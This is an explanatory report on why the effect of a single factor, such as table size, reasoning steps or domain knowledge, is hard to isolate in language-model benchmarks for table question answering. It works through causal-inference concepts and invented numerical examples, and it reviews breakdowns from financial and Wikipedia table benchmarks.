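# Confounding in language model evaluation: why single factors are hard to isolate with real benchmark data

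## What benchmark scores record and what researchers want to know from them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with correct answers written in advance. Each question, the material needed to answer it and its reference answer form an item. Researchers run the model on every item, compare its replies with the reference answers and report its accuracy, the share of items it got right.

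Accuracy is an average over the whole collection, but researchers often want to know something narrower, such as whether a model can handle long documents, or whether its errors come from the arithmetic or the specialist vocabulary. They can sort the items by the property in question and compare accuracy between the groups. However, real questions rarely differ in only one property. If the longer documents in a collection also tend to have harder questions, a fall in accuracy with length could come from either the length or the difficulty, and question difficulty is then a confounder.

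Table question answering illustrates this well because table size is easy to measure and questions about tables break into steps. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) describes the usual form of the task, in which a model receives a question in ordinary language and a single table, sometimes with a passage of text, and must return a cell, a calculated value or a few words.

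### One item, taken apart

A small example comes from Srivastava, Malik and colleagues (2024), who studied financial questions of this sort in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering*. The table lists some assets of the bank Goldman Sachs, in millions of dollars:

| | December 2017 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instruments | 15,395 | 18,035 |
| Derivatives | 3,802 | 5,190 |
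| Other financial assets | 4 | 55 |

To find the growth rate of "other financial assets" from 2016 to 2017, a model has to find the right row and read the two cells in the right order. The order is easy to get wrong because the later year comes first. The model also has to know that a growth rate is the change divided by the starting value, which the table doesn't state. Then it has to calculate (4 − 55) / 55 ≈ −0.927, a fall of about 93%. If the final number is wrong, the score doesn't show which step failed.

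The answer printed beneath the table is "55 - 4 = 51", which is a difference in millions of dollars with its sign dropped, not a growth rate. A marker who followed it would fail a model that had solved the problem correctly.

Such errors are common enough to matter. When Tang, E and colleagues (2025) rechecked existing financial benchmarks for *FinanceReasoning*, they corrected 55 of the 795 reference answers in one test set and reworded another 58 ambiguous questions. They also tightened the marking rules. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.9% on the original version, slightly below DeepSeek-V3, and 87.4% on the revised version, above DeepSeek-V3. The revised items make up about 14% of the set, so they can explain at most about 14 points of the 26.5-point gain. The rest must come from other changes in how the test was run or marked.

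Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) built *FinQA*, a widely used set of 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about company earnings reports. Each item contains the report text, a table, the question, a short program of calculations and the result. A model earns credit if its program produces the right result, and Chen and colleagues warn that this overrates models that reach the right number by luck. Other benchmarks compare final answers directly or use multiple-choice questions, so an accuracy of 80% represents a different achievement under each rule.

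### Three factors, each with several measures

The Goldman Sachs question involves the three properties that researchers most often want to study, which are the size of the table, the type of reasoning and the domain knowledge needed. In this report, a factor is any such property of an item. None of the three has a single agreed measure.

Papers measure **table size** differently, even though it seems simple. Srivastava and colleagues count rows. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications standards, uses both rows and columns: a small table has at most 5 rows and 4 columns, and a large one has more than 20 rows or more than 8 columns. Under that rule, a table with 21 rows and 2 columns (42 cells) is large, while one with 20 rows and 8 columns (160 cells) is only medium.

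Many researchers prefer to count tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *RADAR*, explain that one cell may hold a short number and another a whole paragraph. But a token count also depends on the format of the table. When Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same Wikipedia tables in different formats for *TABQAWORLD*, the tables averaged 469 tokens in JSON, which repeats the column names in every row, and 417 in Markdown, which gives them once.

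The word "large" therefore means different sizes in different papers. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) applies it to anything over 2,000 tokens. *TableRoute* (2026) calls a collection averaging 3,800 tokens only "long" and reserves "massive" for one averaging 5.7 million. The average table in *FinQA* has about 6 rows and 59 tokens, which makes it small by the token rule but medium by the row rule of *TeleTables*.

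**Reasoning type** can mean the kind of operation a question requires or the number of operations. Ezzakri and colleagues label each question as a lookup, a count, arithmetic, a comparison, an average or a choice under several criteria. They separately label how much of the table the question draws on, from one cell to all of it. Srivastava and colleagues sort questions into twelve mathematical concepts and also count the arithmetic steps. In *FinQA*, 59% of the reference programs have one step, 33% have two and 8% have three or more, so overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on one- or two-step calculations.

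When counting reasoning steps, *FinQA* treats finding the maximum of a table row and adding two numbers as one operation each, although only finding the maximum takes more work as the table gets wider. Some measures of reasoning are therefore partly tied to table size before any model is scored.

**Domain knowledge** is the hardest to pin down, since it consists of what the item leaves out: formulas, conventions and facts that the writer of the question took for granted. Researchers have tried at least four ways of getting at it:

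- Label the questions. Srivastava and colleagues have a category for those that rely on an unstated formula, such as return on investment.
- Compare people. On a sample of *FinQA* questions, finance professionals averaged 91% and general crowd workers 51%. Some of that gap may be care and practice rather than knowledge.
- Take the table away. Without it, the best general-purpose model that Ezzakri and colleagues tried answered 40.6% of their questions. This picks up remembered facts from the standards, and says little about formulas.
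- Supply the knowledge. Tang and colleagues gave models access to a library of financial functions written in Python, and the accuracy of GPT-4o rose from 83.2% to 91.6%. A ready-made function hands over the order of the calculation along with the formula, though, so part of the gain may belong under reasoning.

A researcher who reports an effect of "domain knowledge" could mean any of these, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

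### Reading the table or writing code

A model's score also depends on how the researcher runs it. Gu and colleagues compare two common set-ups. In direct prompting, the model reads the table as text, reasons in words and answers in one turn. A code agent gets the same text plus a tool for running Python, so it can write a short program, look at the output and try again.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether it answers directly or writes code. On clean tables of about 8,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 17% of answers right by direct prompting and 98% as a code agent. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 83% and 100%. A program adds up 500 numbers as reliably as 5, so the number of rows should matter much less when the model can write code. Any measured effect of table size is therefore specific to the model and how it was run.

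The labels can mean different things in different papers, so they need checking. Srivastava and colleagues' "Direct" set-up forbids the model to explain its answer, which is considerably more restrictive than what Gu and colleagues call direct prompting.

### Three questions put to the same chart

Suppose a researcher has picked the measures and run the model. Ezzakri and colleagues report results of this kind for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the table supplied:

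| Group of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 500 | 91.2% |
| Direct lookup | 94.7% |
| Several criteria at once | 62.5% |
| Small tables | 100.0% |
| Large tables | 88.0% |

Readers tend to ask three different things of such a chart.

The top row gives the model's accuracy on this collection, provided the reference answers and the marking are sound. That accuracy applies to another collection only if the mix of items is similar.

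The other rows help predict which items the model will fail. Someone asking it a question with several criteria should expect more errors than on a lookup, and someone using a large table should expect more than with a small one. Neither prediction requires knowing the cause of the errors. Even if large tables did no harm themselves and only came with harder questions, table size would still help predict errors on new items from the same kind of source.

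Researchers want to know what would happen if only one factor changed. For example, would accuracy rise by 12 points if they deleted the irrelevant rows from a large table and asked the same question again? The chart cannot show this, because the questions about small tables were different questions about different tables, and they may have needed less arithmetic or fewer cells.

Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly and 0 if it does not, and let S be the size of the item's table. Accuracy on the collection is E[Y], the average of Y. The forecast for large tables is E[Y | S = large], the average over items that happen to have large tables. The what-if question concerns E[Y(small) − Y(large)], where Y(small) and Y(large) are the results for the same item with a small and a large version of its table. An ordinary benchmark contains only one version of each item, so one of these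 two results is always missing.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) draws a similar distinction in comparing models, between how well a model would do on average and how well it would do in a given context. It treats these as different targets that suit different decisions. On a benchmark, comparing models is easier than isolating the effect of table size, because a researcher can run two models on identical items. To vary only the size of a table, the researcher has to edit the table while keeping the question, its wording and the necessary cells the same.

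Researchers need to isolate a factor only to answer the what-if question. Ordinary phrasing makes this question hard to distinguish from the forecast. Ezzakri and colleagues write that greater structural complexity is "associated with" lower accuracy, and elsewhere that performance "degrades systematically" with it. Both phrases describe the same percentages, but the second suggests that simplifying a table would raise accuracy.

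### Who needs the what-if answer

People who build models need to know what causes errors to decide what to fix. Training on longer inputs might help if long tables cause the errors, but not if missing formulas do. Ezzakri and colleagues trained a small model on telecommunications documents, which addressed one weakness far better than another. Without the table, the model's score rose from 26% to 58%, well above every general-purpose model they tested. With the table, it scored 65%, compared with 92.6% for the best general-purpose model. Lack of knowledge of the field was the main obstacle when the table was missing, but not when it was provided.

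Choosing a method raises the same issue. *TableRoute* picks a way of answering for each table, on the reasoning that reading a whole table remains possible at a few thousand tokens but becomes less reliable. That is sensible if size makes the difference, but a result in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* shows how the inference can mislead. Of two methods tested there, Chain-of-Table did better as tables got larger and Tree-of-Table did worse, although both saw equally limited views of each table. The paper concludes that size alone cannot directly account for the pattern and turns to differences between the datasets. The pattern is therefore not enough reason to choose Chain-of-Table for large tables.

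Other people simply rely on the scores. If a bank wants a model to read 200-row spreadsheets, a *FinQA* score doesn't measure performance on tables that long, because Chen and colleagues excluded every table with more than 20 rows. To apply the score to its spreadsheets, the bank has to make an assumption about how extra rows affect performance when the questions stay the same.

### The claim that it cannot be done

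In the limitations section of their 2024 paper, Srivastava and colleagues write that many variables affect performance at once and that "isolating a single factor is challenging and cannot be done with real-world data." They suggest that later studies simulate controlled scenarios on synthetic datasets, whose items a program generates to specification.

The sentence claims both that isolation is challenging, which hardly anyone would dispute, and that it *cannot be done*, which is a much stronger claim. How strong depends on what counts as real-world data. The term could mean benchmark items exactly as people collected them, in which case the claim is about what sorting and statistics can extract from existing scores. It could also cover anything made from real tables, including a real table from which a researcher has removed half the rows. Researchers openly disagree about the claim on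 this broader reading. Gu and colleagues built *RADAR* from real public tables, and they list isolating the effect of table size among its three design goals.

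## Why a trend in benchmark data is not the effect of one factor

To judge whether real data can isolate a factor, it helps to define the factor's effect precisely and to specify how a trend across existing items can differ from that effect. Statisticians worked out both for medicine and the social sciences, and most of their findings also apply to benchmarks.

### The same question on a larger table

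The what-if question is how a model's result on the same item would differ between a small and a large table. Building on work by Donald Rubin, Holland (1986) defines an effect in *Statistics and Causal Inference* as the difference between two potential responses of the same unit. Here the unit is a model answering one question, and the effect of a larger table is Y(large) − Y(small), where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect is −1 if the larger table turns a right answer into a wrong one, +1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the result stays the same.

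Nobody can observe the same unit's response under both conditions, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Researchers can instead compare averages over many units, or they can test the same unit twice and assume that its response doesn't depend on when it is tested and that the first test doesn't affect the second. Those assumptions are risky for a pupil but fairly safe for a language model with fixed weights, which keeps nothing from one fresh session to the next, although its answers can vary by chance and a company may update the model between runs. The main obstacle with benchmarks is therefore that nobody has written the second version of the item.

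Measuring the effect of a larger table requires deciding what "larger" means. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, hold that a causal question is well defined only once someone has specified the action that would bring about the alternative. The Goldman Sachs table, for example, has three rows of assets and two years of figures. A researcher could add fifty rows about other assets, which the model would have to skip. Adding ten more years of figures would make it easier to pick the wrong pair of columns. Splitting "other financial assets" into a dozen smaller entries would force the model to add them up first. All of these changes make the table larger, but there is no reason to expect them to hurt performance equally.

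### What the observed difference contains

Most reported results on table size come from studies that never changed the size of a table. *TableMaster* (2025), for instance, ran three OpenAI models on existing items and then split the results by rows, columns, cells and tokens.

Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell (2016), in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, draw the same distinction between forecasting an outcome and asking what would happen if we changed something. A forecast only requires conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at the cases that already have a certain value. The what-if question is about intervening, which means setting the value, written do(X = x). In their example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so days with low sales have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not prevent any crime.

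For table size, the observed difference splits into two parts:

E[Y | large] − E[Y | small] = E[Y(large) − Y(small) | large] + ( E[Y(small) | large] − E[Y(small) | small] )

The first term on the right is the effect of table size on the questions that have large tables. The term in brackets is the difference between the two groups' average scores if every question had a small table. It is zero only if the questions with large tables are, on average, no harder in themselves than the others.

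Confounders, which influence both the factor under study and accuracy, make the bracket differ from zero. The kind of document an item comes from could easily be one, since annual reports may contain bigger tables than press releases and also prompt people to write harder questions. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which systems send each user's query to one of several models. If the harder queries go to the larger model, its logged results can look worse than a smaller model's, even if the smaller model would have done no better on those harder queries.

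A trend in benchmark data can involve a factor that has no direct effect on the models. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) tested five models on 607 mathematics problems written by experts. The models failed more often on problems with longer statements (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Failure correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.32, with the length of the reference solution, which the models never saw. Solution length must therefore reflect something else, probably the amount of reasoning a problem needs and, to some extent, how wordy the author was. The length of the problem statement might reflect the same thing, so Cabrera and colleagues call both findings descriptive rather than causal.

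Charting accuracy against each factor separately doesn't isolate that factor's effect. In *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables in scientific papers, accuracy generally falls as tables gain cells and also as the reasoning gets more complex. Both factors may lower accuracy, or one may produce both trends because complex questions tend to come with larger tables.

### A benchmark where size does nothing

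An invented benchmark shows how large the distortion can get. It has 400 items, half with small tables and half with large ones. Some questions require looking up a single cell, and others require several steps. The model gets 90% of lookup questions and 50% of multi-step questions right, regardless of table size.

| | Lookup | Multi-step | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tables | 144 of 160 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
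| Large tables | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

A chart of accuracy by table size would show a 24-point drop from small to large tables. The whole drop comes from the mix of questions, since 80% of the small-table questions are lookups and only 20% of the large-table ones are.

The remedy is to give both sizes the same mix. Let z stand for the type of question. The observed accuracy at a given size is

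P(correct | size) = Σ P(correct | size, z) P(z | size),

where the sum runs over the question types. Each type counts in proportion to how common it is *at that size*. Now imagine that someone gave every item in the benchmark a large table. Two things would stay as they were. The overall mix of question types would not change, because enlarging a table doesn't rewrite the question. Nor would the accuracy on, say, multi-step questions with large tables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use these two constants to derive what they call the adjustment formula:

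P(correct | do(size)) = Σ P(correct | size, z) P(z)

The only change is that P(z) replaces P(z | size), so each type counts in proportion to how common it is in the benchmark as a whole. The invented benchmark has 200 questions of each type, so both weights are one half. Small and large tables then both score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, so the estimated effect of size is zero, which is correct.

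The formula gives the right answer only under four assumptions. First, the recorded factors z must account for every difference in difficulty between items with large tables and other items, apart from the effect of size itself. Second, none of these factors can be a result of table size. Third, every type of question must occur with both small and large tables. Fourth, deliberately enlarging a table must have no side effects, so that a lookup question moved to a large table behaves like the lookup questions already there. Regression can handle many factors at once, but it needs versions of the same assumptions.

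Now suppose that large tables actually help a little, perhaps because they come with clearer labels:

| | Lookup | Multi-step | All items | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tables | 144 of 160 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 82% | 70% |
| Large tables | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 88 of 160 (55%) | 62.5% | 73.75% |

The model does better with large tables on both types of question, but its overall score with large tables is 19.5 points lower. With an equal mix of question types, it scores 3.75 points higher with large tables. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) defines it as a clear preference that appears in both subgroups but reverses or vanishes when they are pooled. The earlier version of the benchmark had no difference within either group, so by this definition it shows ordinary confounding rather than the paradox, although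 some older definitions include it.

Such reversals occur in practice. Buyl and De Bie (2022) describe the best-known one in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. When Buyl and De Bie weight the acceptance rates in these departments by each department's total number of applicants, women have the higher average rate.

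The pooled 62.5% is still the right forecast for large tables from the same source. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay similarly argue that either the pooled table or the separate ones can be right for the same data, depending on what the reader wants to know.

### When splitting the items misleads

Splitting the items as finely as possible is not always safe. Simpson (1951) describes a counterexample in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, the paper that gave the paradox its name. He imagines a pack of cards that a baby has played with. The baby preferred red cards to black and court cards (kings, queens and knaves) to plain ones, so red cards and court cards are more often dirty. An investigator who sorts the pack by dirt finds that red cards are more often plain than black cards, both among the dirty cards (8 of 12, against 5 of 8) and among the clean ones (12 of 14, against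 15 of 18). In the whole pack, 20 of the 26 cards in each colour are plain. The sensible answer is that colour and rank are unrelated, and that sorting by dirt created the apparent relationship.

Simpson then uses the same numbers for a medical example, replacing the cards with patients, the colours with survival and death, and dirty and clean with male and female. Treated men survive more often than untreated men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7), and so do treated women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5), but in the pooled table half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. This time the separate tables give the sensible answer, since a treatment that helps both men and women has value.

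The arithmetic is identical in the two stories, so an investigator cannot work out from the numbers alone which table to believe. The stories differ in how the groups came about. Patients were male or female before anyone treated them, whereas the cards became dirty after their colour and rank were set, and because of both. A researcher using a benchmark likewise has to know where a property of an item comes from before deciding whether to hold that property fixed.

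**Consequences of size.** Some properties of an item change because the table is larger. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a larger table contains more information, which makes the relevant evidence harder to find. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) adds that a long table may not fit in the model's input, so part of it is cut off, and that models are poor at exact comparisons across many values. These properties are mediating factors, through which a larger table lowers performance.

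Suppose a researcher compares 10-row tables with 200-row tables, but only among items with the same number of distractors (wrong rows that look like the right one). This comparison can test whether length itself hurts accuracy, but it leaves out any harm from extra distractors. It is therefore the wrong way to estimate how accuracy would change if a table grew, because a longer table would normally have more distractors. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point with a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure at the end of the trial gives the wrong answer about the drug's total effect.

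Whether a researcher can safely control for reasoning when estimating the effect of table size depends on how reasoning is measured. The question "What is the total of this column?" requires a sum whether the table is small or large, so a researcher can safely hold the label "sum" fixed. But the number of additions rises from 4 to 199 as the column grows from 5 numbers to 200, so matching items on that number removes part of the effect of size. Two studies could therefore both control for "reasoning" and estimate different effects.

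Benchmarks that keep only the items models get wrong have a problem similar to that of Simpson's dirty cards. A model's failure on an item, like the dirt on a card, can result from several properties at once, so keeping only the failures makes previously unrelated properties correlated. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) lists it among the standard pitfalls of causal inference.

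For a table example, take 400 questions, 100 for each combination of small or large table and formula stated or unstated. Size and formula are unrelated. A screening model fails 10% of the items with neither difficulty, 50% of those with one and 90% of those with both. The benchmark's builders keep what it failed:

| | Formula stated | Formula unstated | Share with unstated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
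| Small tables | 10 items | 50 items | 83% |
| Large tables | 50 items | 90 items | 64% |

The screening removes most easy questions about small tables, so most of the small-table questions that remain are hard for another reason. Suppose a second model fails at the same rates within each combination. On the original 400 items, it would fail 30% of the questions with small tables and 70% of those with large ones, a gap of 40 points. On the remaining items, it would fail 43.3% and 75.7%, a gap of 32.4 points, so the screening reduces the measured effect of table size by about a fifth.

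Builders of hard benchmarks deliberately select problems that models fail. Cabrera and colleagues tried each candidate problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised those that did not make the models fail. Their correlations with length describe the problems they kept, and could be stronger or weaker among mathematics problems in general.

### Missing combinations, missing labels and uneven effects

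Even if a researcher has chosen the right factors to hold fixed and nobody has selected the items by failure, the data may lack **overlap**, the condition that every combination of factors to be compared occurs. Without its 40 multi-step questions about small tables, for example, the invented benchmark would not provide one of the accuracies that the adjustment formula requires. That accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, so with an equal mix of questions, the score for small tables could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The effect of large tables could then be anywhere from a gain of 28.75 points to a loss of 21.25. A researcher can narrow that range only by assuming something about the missing items, such as that table size affects multi-step questions exactly as it affects lookups.

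Poor overlap makes an adjusted estimate unreliable long before a group is empty. Only 40 lookup questions in the invented benchmark have large tables, but in the equal mix they make up half of the large-table score, so each is worth 1.25 points. The model got 37 of them right. If it had got 36 right, or 90%, the adjusted advantage for large tables would have been 2.5 points instead of 3.75, so a single question accounts for a third of it.

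**Unrecorded factors** are harder to notice because nothing in the data looks wrong. Suppose some multi-step questions need a formula that isn't stated, and nobody has labelled which ones. Whatever the table size, the model gets 60% right when no formula is needed and 20% when one is. Of the 40 multi-step questions with small tables, 10 need a formula. Of the 160 with large tables, 80 do. The model then scores 50% on the multi-step questions with small tables and 40% on those with large tables. A researcher who has separated lookups from multi-step questions would still find a 10-point fall between small and large tables, even though table size has no effect on the model's accuracy here.

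Careful labelling makes confounding less likely but does not rule it out. Srivastava and colleagues labelled more factors than most. Besides arithmetic steps, mathematical concepts and rows, they recorded how deep the relevant cells are in the table's hierarchy of headings and what share of the cells is empty, though only for one of their four datasets. They did not label the length of the text that accompanies the table, and longer tables could easily come with longer texts.

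A researcher does not need to record every confounder. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug trial that did not record patients' social class. Class affects who takes the drug, but it affects recovery only through body weight, so holding weight fixed is enough to remove the confounding. By the same reasoning, if the source document affects accuracy only through table size and the type of question, a researcher who knows the type of question can ignore the source. A researcher usually cannot tell from the data alone whether the source also affects accuracy in other ways. If it might, they can at least work out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole trend.

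**Interaction** means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, so table size, for example, may have no single effect. Suppose a larger table doesn't change scores on lookups but lowers them by 20 points on multi-step questions. The average loss is then 10 points in an equal mix of the two, and 16 points if four in five questions are multi-step. Both averages are correct, but neither is much use to someone with a different mix of questions.

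In *CRAFT* (2026), the effect of table size seems to depend on the task. On WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, all the methods tested lost accuracy as tables grew. On TabFact, where the model judges whether a statement about a table is true, accuracy had no significant correlation with table size. *CRAFT* suggests that this is because checking a claim mainly requires finding the relevant cells. That's plausible, but the two tests used very different sizes. A "large" table was one above 4,000 tokens on WikiTQ and one above 800 tokens on TabFact, so a table of 1,900 tokens would count as small on WikiTQ and large on TabFact. Checking statements may be less sensitive to size, or the TabFact tables may have been too small to reduce accuracy.

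Whether two factors interact can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose larger tables lower accuracy from 90% to 80% on lookups and from 50% to 40% on multi-step questions. Both lose 10 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But there is one in the ratio of right to wrong answers, which falls by more than half on lookups, from 9 to 4, and by a third on multi-step questions, from 1 to about 0.67. Simpson noticed the same discrepancy between death rates and the ratio of deaths to survivals. A researcher who claims that table size hurts hard questions more therefore needs to specify the scale.

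### Why more items of the same kind do not help

Collecting a bigger benchmark reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't remove confounding. In the original version of the invented benchmark, with 200 items of each size, the 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 20,000 items of each size and the same mix of questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points. The researcher would be very sure that the gap lies between 23 and 25 points, even though the effect of size would still be zero.

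Frauen and colleagues describe this as the difference between estimating a quantity precisely and being able to recover it from the data at all. Their example is an automated judge that favours long answers. Having it mark more answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. The tiny p-values in benchmark papers call for similar caution. Cabrera and colleagues found correlations with length that would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand tries, but chance was not the main alternative explanation for them.

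Adding items of a *different* kind can help a great deal. In the invented benchmark, another 120 multi-step questions about small tables and 120 lookups about large ones would even out the mix, and the gap would disappear without any statistical adjustment. Randomly choosing which questions get an enlarged table would be even better. The two groups would then differ only by chance in everything else, including factors nobody thought to record, so a larger sample would bring the estimate closer to the effect.

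Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, recommends randomizing wherever possible but considers carefully controlled nonrandomized data a reasonable and often necessary basis for estimating effects. Existing benchmark scores are nonrandomized data, so on Rubin's view the claim that isolation "cannot be done" with them is too strong if the researcher has recorded the relevant factors and the items overlap enough to compare.

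## What breakdowns of real table benchmarks show

The easiest way to study a factor is a breakdown, which compares accuracy between groups of existing items sorted by one recorded property. Several papers that do this also propose a cause for the trend they find, and they often report enough numbers for readers to test that explanation.

### Arithmetic steps in financial questions

Srivastava and colleagues tested six models on four datasets of financial questions. TATQA and FinQA combine tables with text. ConvFinQA arranges its questions as conversations, so one question can refer back to another. Multihiertt uses tables with several levels of headings, and some of its questions involve more than one table.

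Srivastava and colleagues labelled five properties of the items, but their preprint reports accuracy only by arithmetic steps and by mathematical concept. The appendix charts only the number of items at each level of the other three properties: heading depth, empty cells, and rows, which they counted only in FinQA and Multihiertt. The abstract mentions sensitivity to table complexity, but the preprint has no accuracy figures by table size.

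Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, except in ConvFinQA, where it went up at two steps. Srivastava and colleagues take the general fall as a sign that models struggle to retrieve information and reason as complexity grows. That is probably part of the reason, but questions with more steps can differ in other ways. For example, many financial formulas take several operations, so these questions may also need more domain knowledge.

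The steps also differ in difficulty. In a side experiment, Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,600 bare arithmetic problems, 650 for each basic operation, with numbers of very different magnitudes. The larger models did much better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The magnitude of the numbers also mattered more for multiplication and division, so one division with awkward numbers can be harder than two additions.

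Srivastava and colleagues suggest that references to earlier turns may explain the ConvFinQA exception, but they leave the question to later work. Their error counts give the idea some support. Misread questions make up 37% of the errors in ConvFinQA, compared with 5% to 16% in the other sets. To answer a follow-up question about "this total", a model has to work out which total is meant, and a count of arithmetic steps doesn't include that work. Such references would explain the exception if they were more common in one-step questions, but the paper doesn't report whether they are.

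Newer results also suggest that the step count leaves out much of what makes a question hard. *V-FiLLM* (2026) tests models on American companies' quarterly reports and on simplified financial statements. On questions with three and four steps, models scored about 20 points lower on the real reports. These are presumably longer and messier and use more specialist terms, so this gap doesn't have a single clear cause either. The best of the six models scored about 98% on both kinds of document, so the trend with step count now appears mainly in weaker models.

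In their breakdown by concept, Srivastava and colleagues left out questions that rely on an unstated financial formula, because these test domain knowledge, and questions about time spans, because there were too few. Leaving out the formula questions makes the remaining concepts easier to compare, since fewer of the differences can come from missing knowledge. But it also means the paper reports no accuracy for the questions that would show how much domain knowledge matters.

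### Counting errors by type

Srivastava and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by what had gone wrong. These are the shares of all errors in each dataset:

| Type of error | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TATQA | Multihiertt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: missing evidence | 10.4% | 8.5% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Extraction: wrong evidence | 25.0% | 14.1% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Reasoning: lack of domain knowledge | 25.0% | 19.7% | 22.4% | 15.5% |
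| Reasoning: misread question | 15.6% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% |
| Calculation | 24.1% | 21.1% | 27.6% | 20.5% |

Extraction errors are the largest group in TATQA and Multihiertt, and reasoning errors are the largest in FinQA and ConvFinQA. Extraction accounts for 52% of errors in Multihiertt, but its complicated tables may not be the cause, because its questions also differ from those in the other datasets. These shares also don't show how often each type of error occurs. Calculation errors make up a smaller share of errors in Multihiertt than in TATQA. But if the shares apply to GPT-4 with the paper's own prompting method, which answered 11% of TATQA questions and 30% of Multihiertt questions incorrectly, then calculation errors occur in about 3 of every 100 TATQA questions and 6 of every 100 Multihiertt questions.

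The labels also depend on judgement. One question asks for the sum of three measures of JPMorgan Chase's capital in 2017, and the table gives each measure under two regulatory methods. The model added the three figures for one method and got $564,589 million. The reference answer, $1,122,758 million, is the sum of all six figures, so it counts each measure twice. Srivastava and colleagues label this case as missing evidence, but the problem could equally be an ambiguous question or a bad reference answer.

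Srivastava and colleagues give each error one label, although they note that a lack of domain knowledge often causes trouble in extraction as well as in reasoning. A model that doesn't know what a term means may look in the wrong row. Their estimate that missing knowledge causes 15.5% to 25% of errors could therefore be too low.

### Table size on Wikipedia questions

*TableMaster* has the most detailed breakdown by table size. It divides the 4,344 WikiTQ test questions into quarters four times, by number of rows, columns, cells and tokens. With direct prompting, accuracy tended to fall as tables grew on all four measures, and weaker models lost more. *TableMaster* attributes the fall to models' difficulty finding relevant data in large tables.

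Agreement between the four measures adds less support than it seems to, because they describe the same tables. A table with more rows generally has more cells and tokens, and its questions are the same whichever measure a researcher sorts by. The quarters also cover very uneven ranges. Most WikiTQ tables have fewer than 20 rows, so one quarter covers only 11 to 15 rows, while the top quarter includes the few tables with more than 100.

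An appendix uses fixed token limits instead, and gives scores for the paper's own method, which picks out the relevant part of each table before answering. The number of questions in each group is not printed, but it can be worked out. Groups of 4,040, 200 and 104 questions reproduce every percentage and both models' overall scores:

| | Under 2,000 tokens | 2,000–4,000 tokens | Over 4,000 tokens |
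|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (worked out) | 4,040 | 200 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.0% | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 70.5% | 70.2% |

About 93% of the questions have tables under 2,000 tokens, so the results for long tables depend on very few items. *TableMaster* cites GPT-4o-mini's drop of only 0.3 points between the medium and large groups as evidence that the method handles large tables well, but with groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is about ±11 points. The drop from the small group to the other two combined is 8.3 points, with a margin of about ±5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

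*TableMaster* also makes its method look more robust than three older ones, whose scores fall further as tables grow. Chain-of-Table, for example, drops from 68.1% on small tables to 44.9% on large ones. Since nearly all the questions have small tables, those scores imply an overall accuracy of about 67%. But elsewhere the paper reports 59.9% for Chain-of-Table with GPT-3.5 Turbo, supposedly the model used for both sets of scores. The scores by table size probably come from another model or another run, so the comparison may confound the method with the model.

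*TableMaster* also breaks down the same questions by type, using OpenAI's o1 model to sort them into 2,692 that need a calculation and 1,652 that don't. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in words, it correctly answered 72.4% of the questions that don't need a calculation and 52.3% of those that do. If questions about longer tables need calculations more often, that explains some of the trend with table size.

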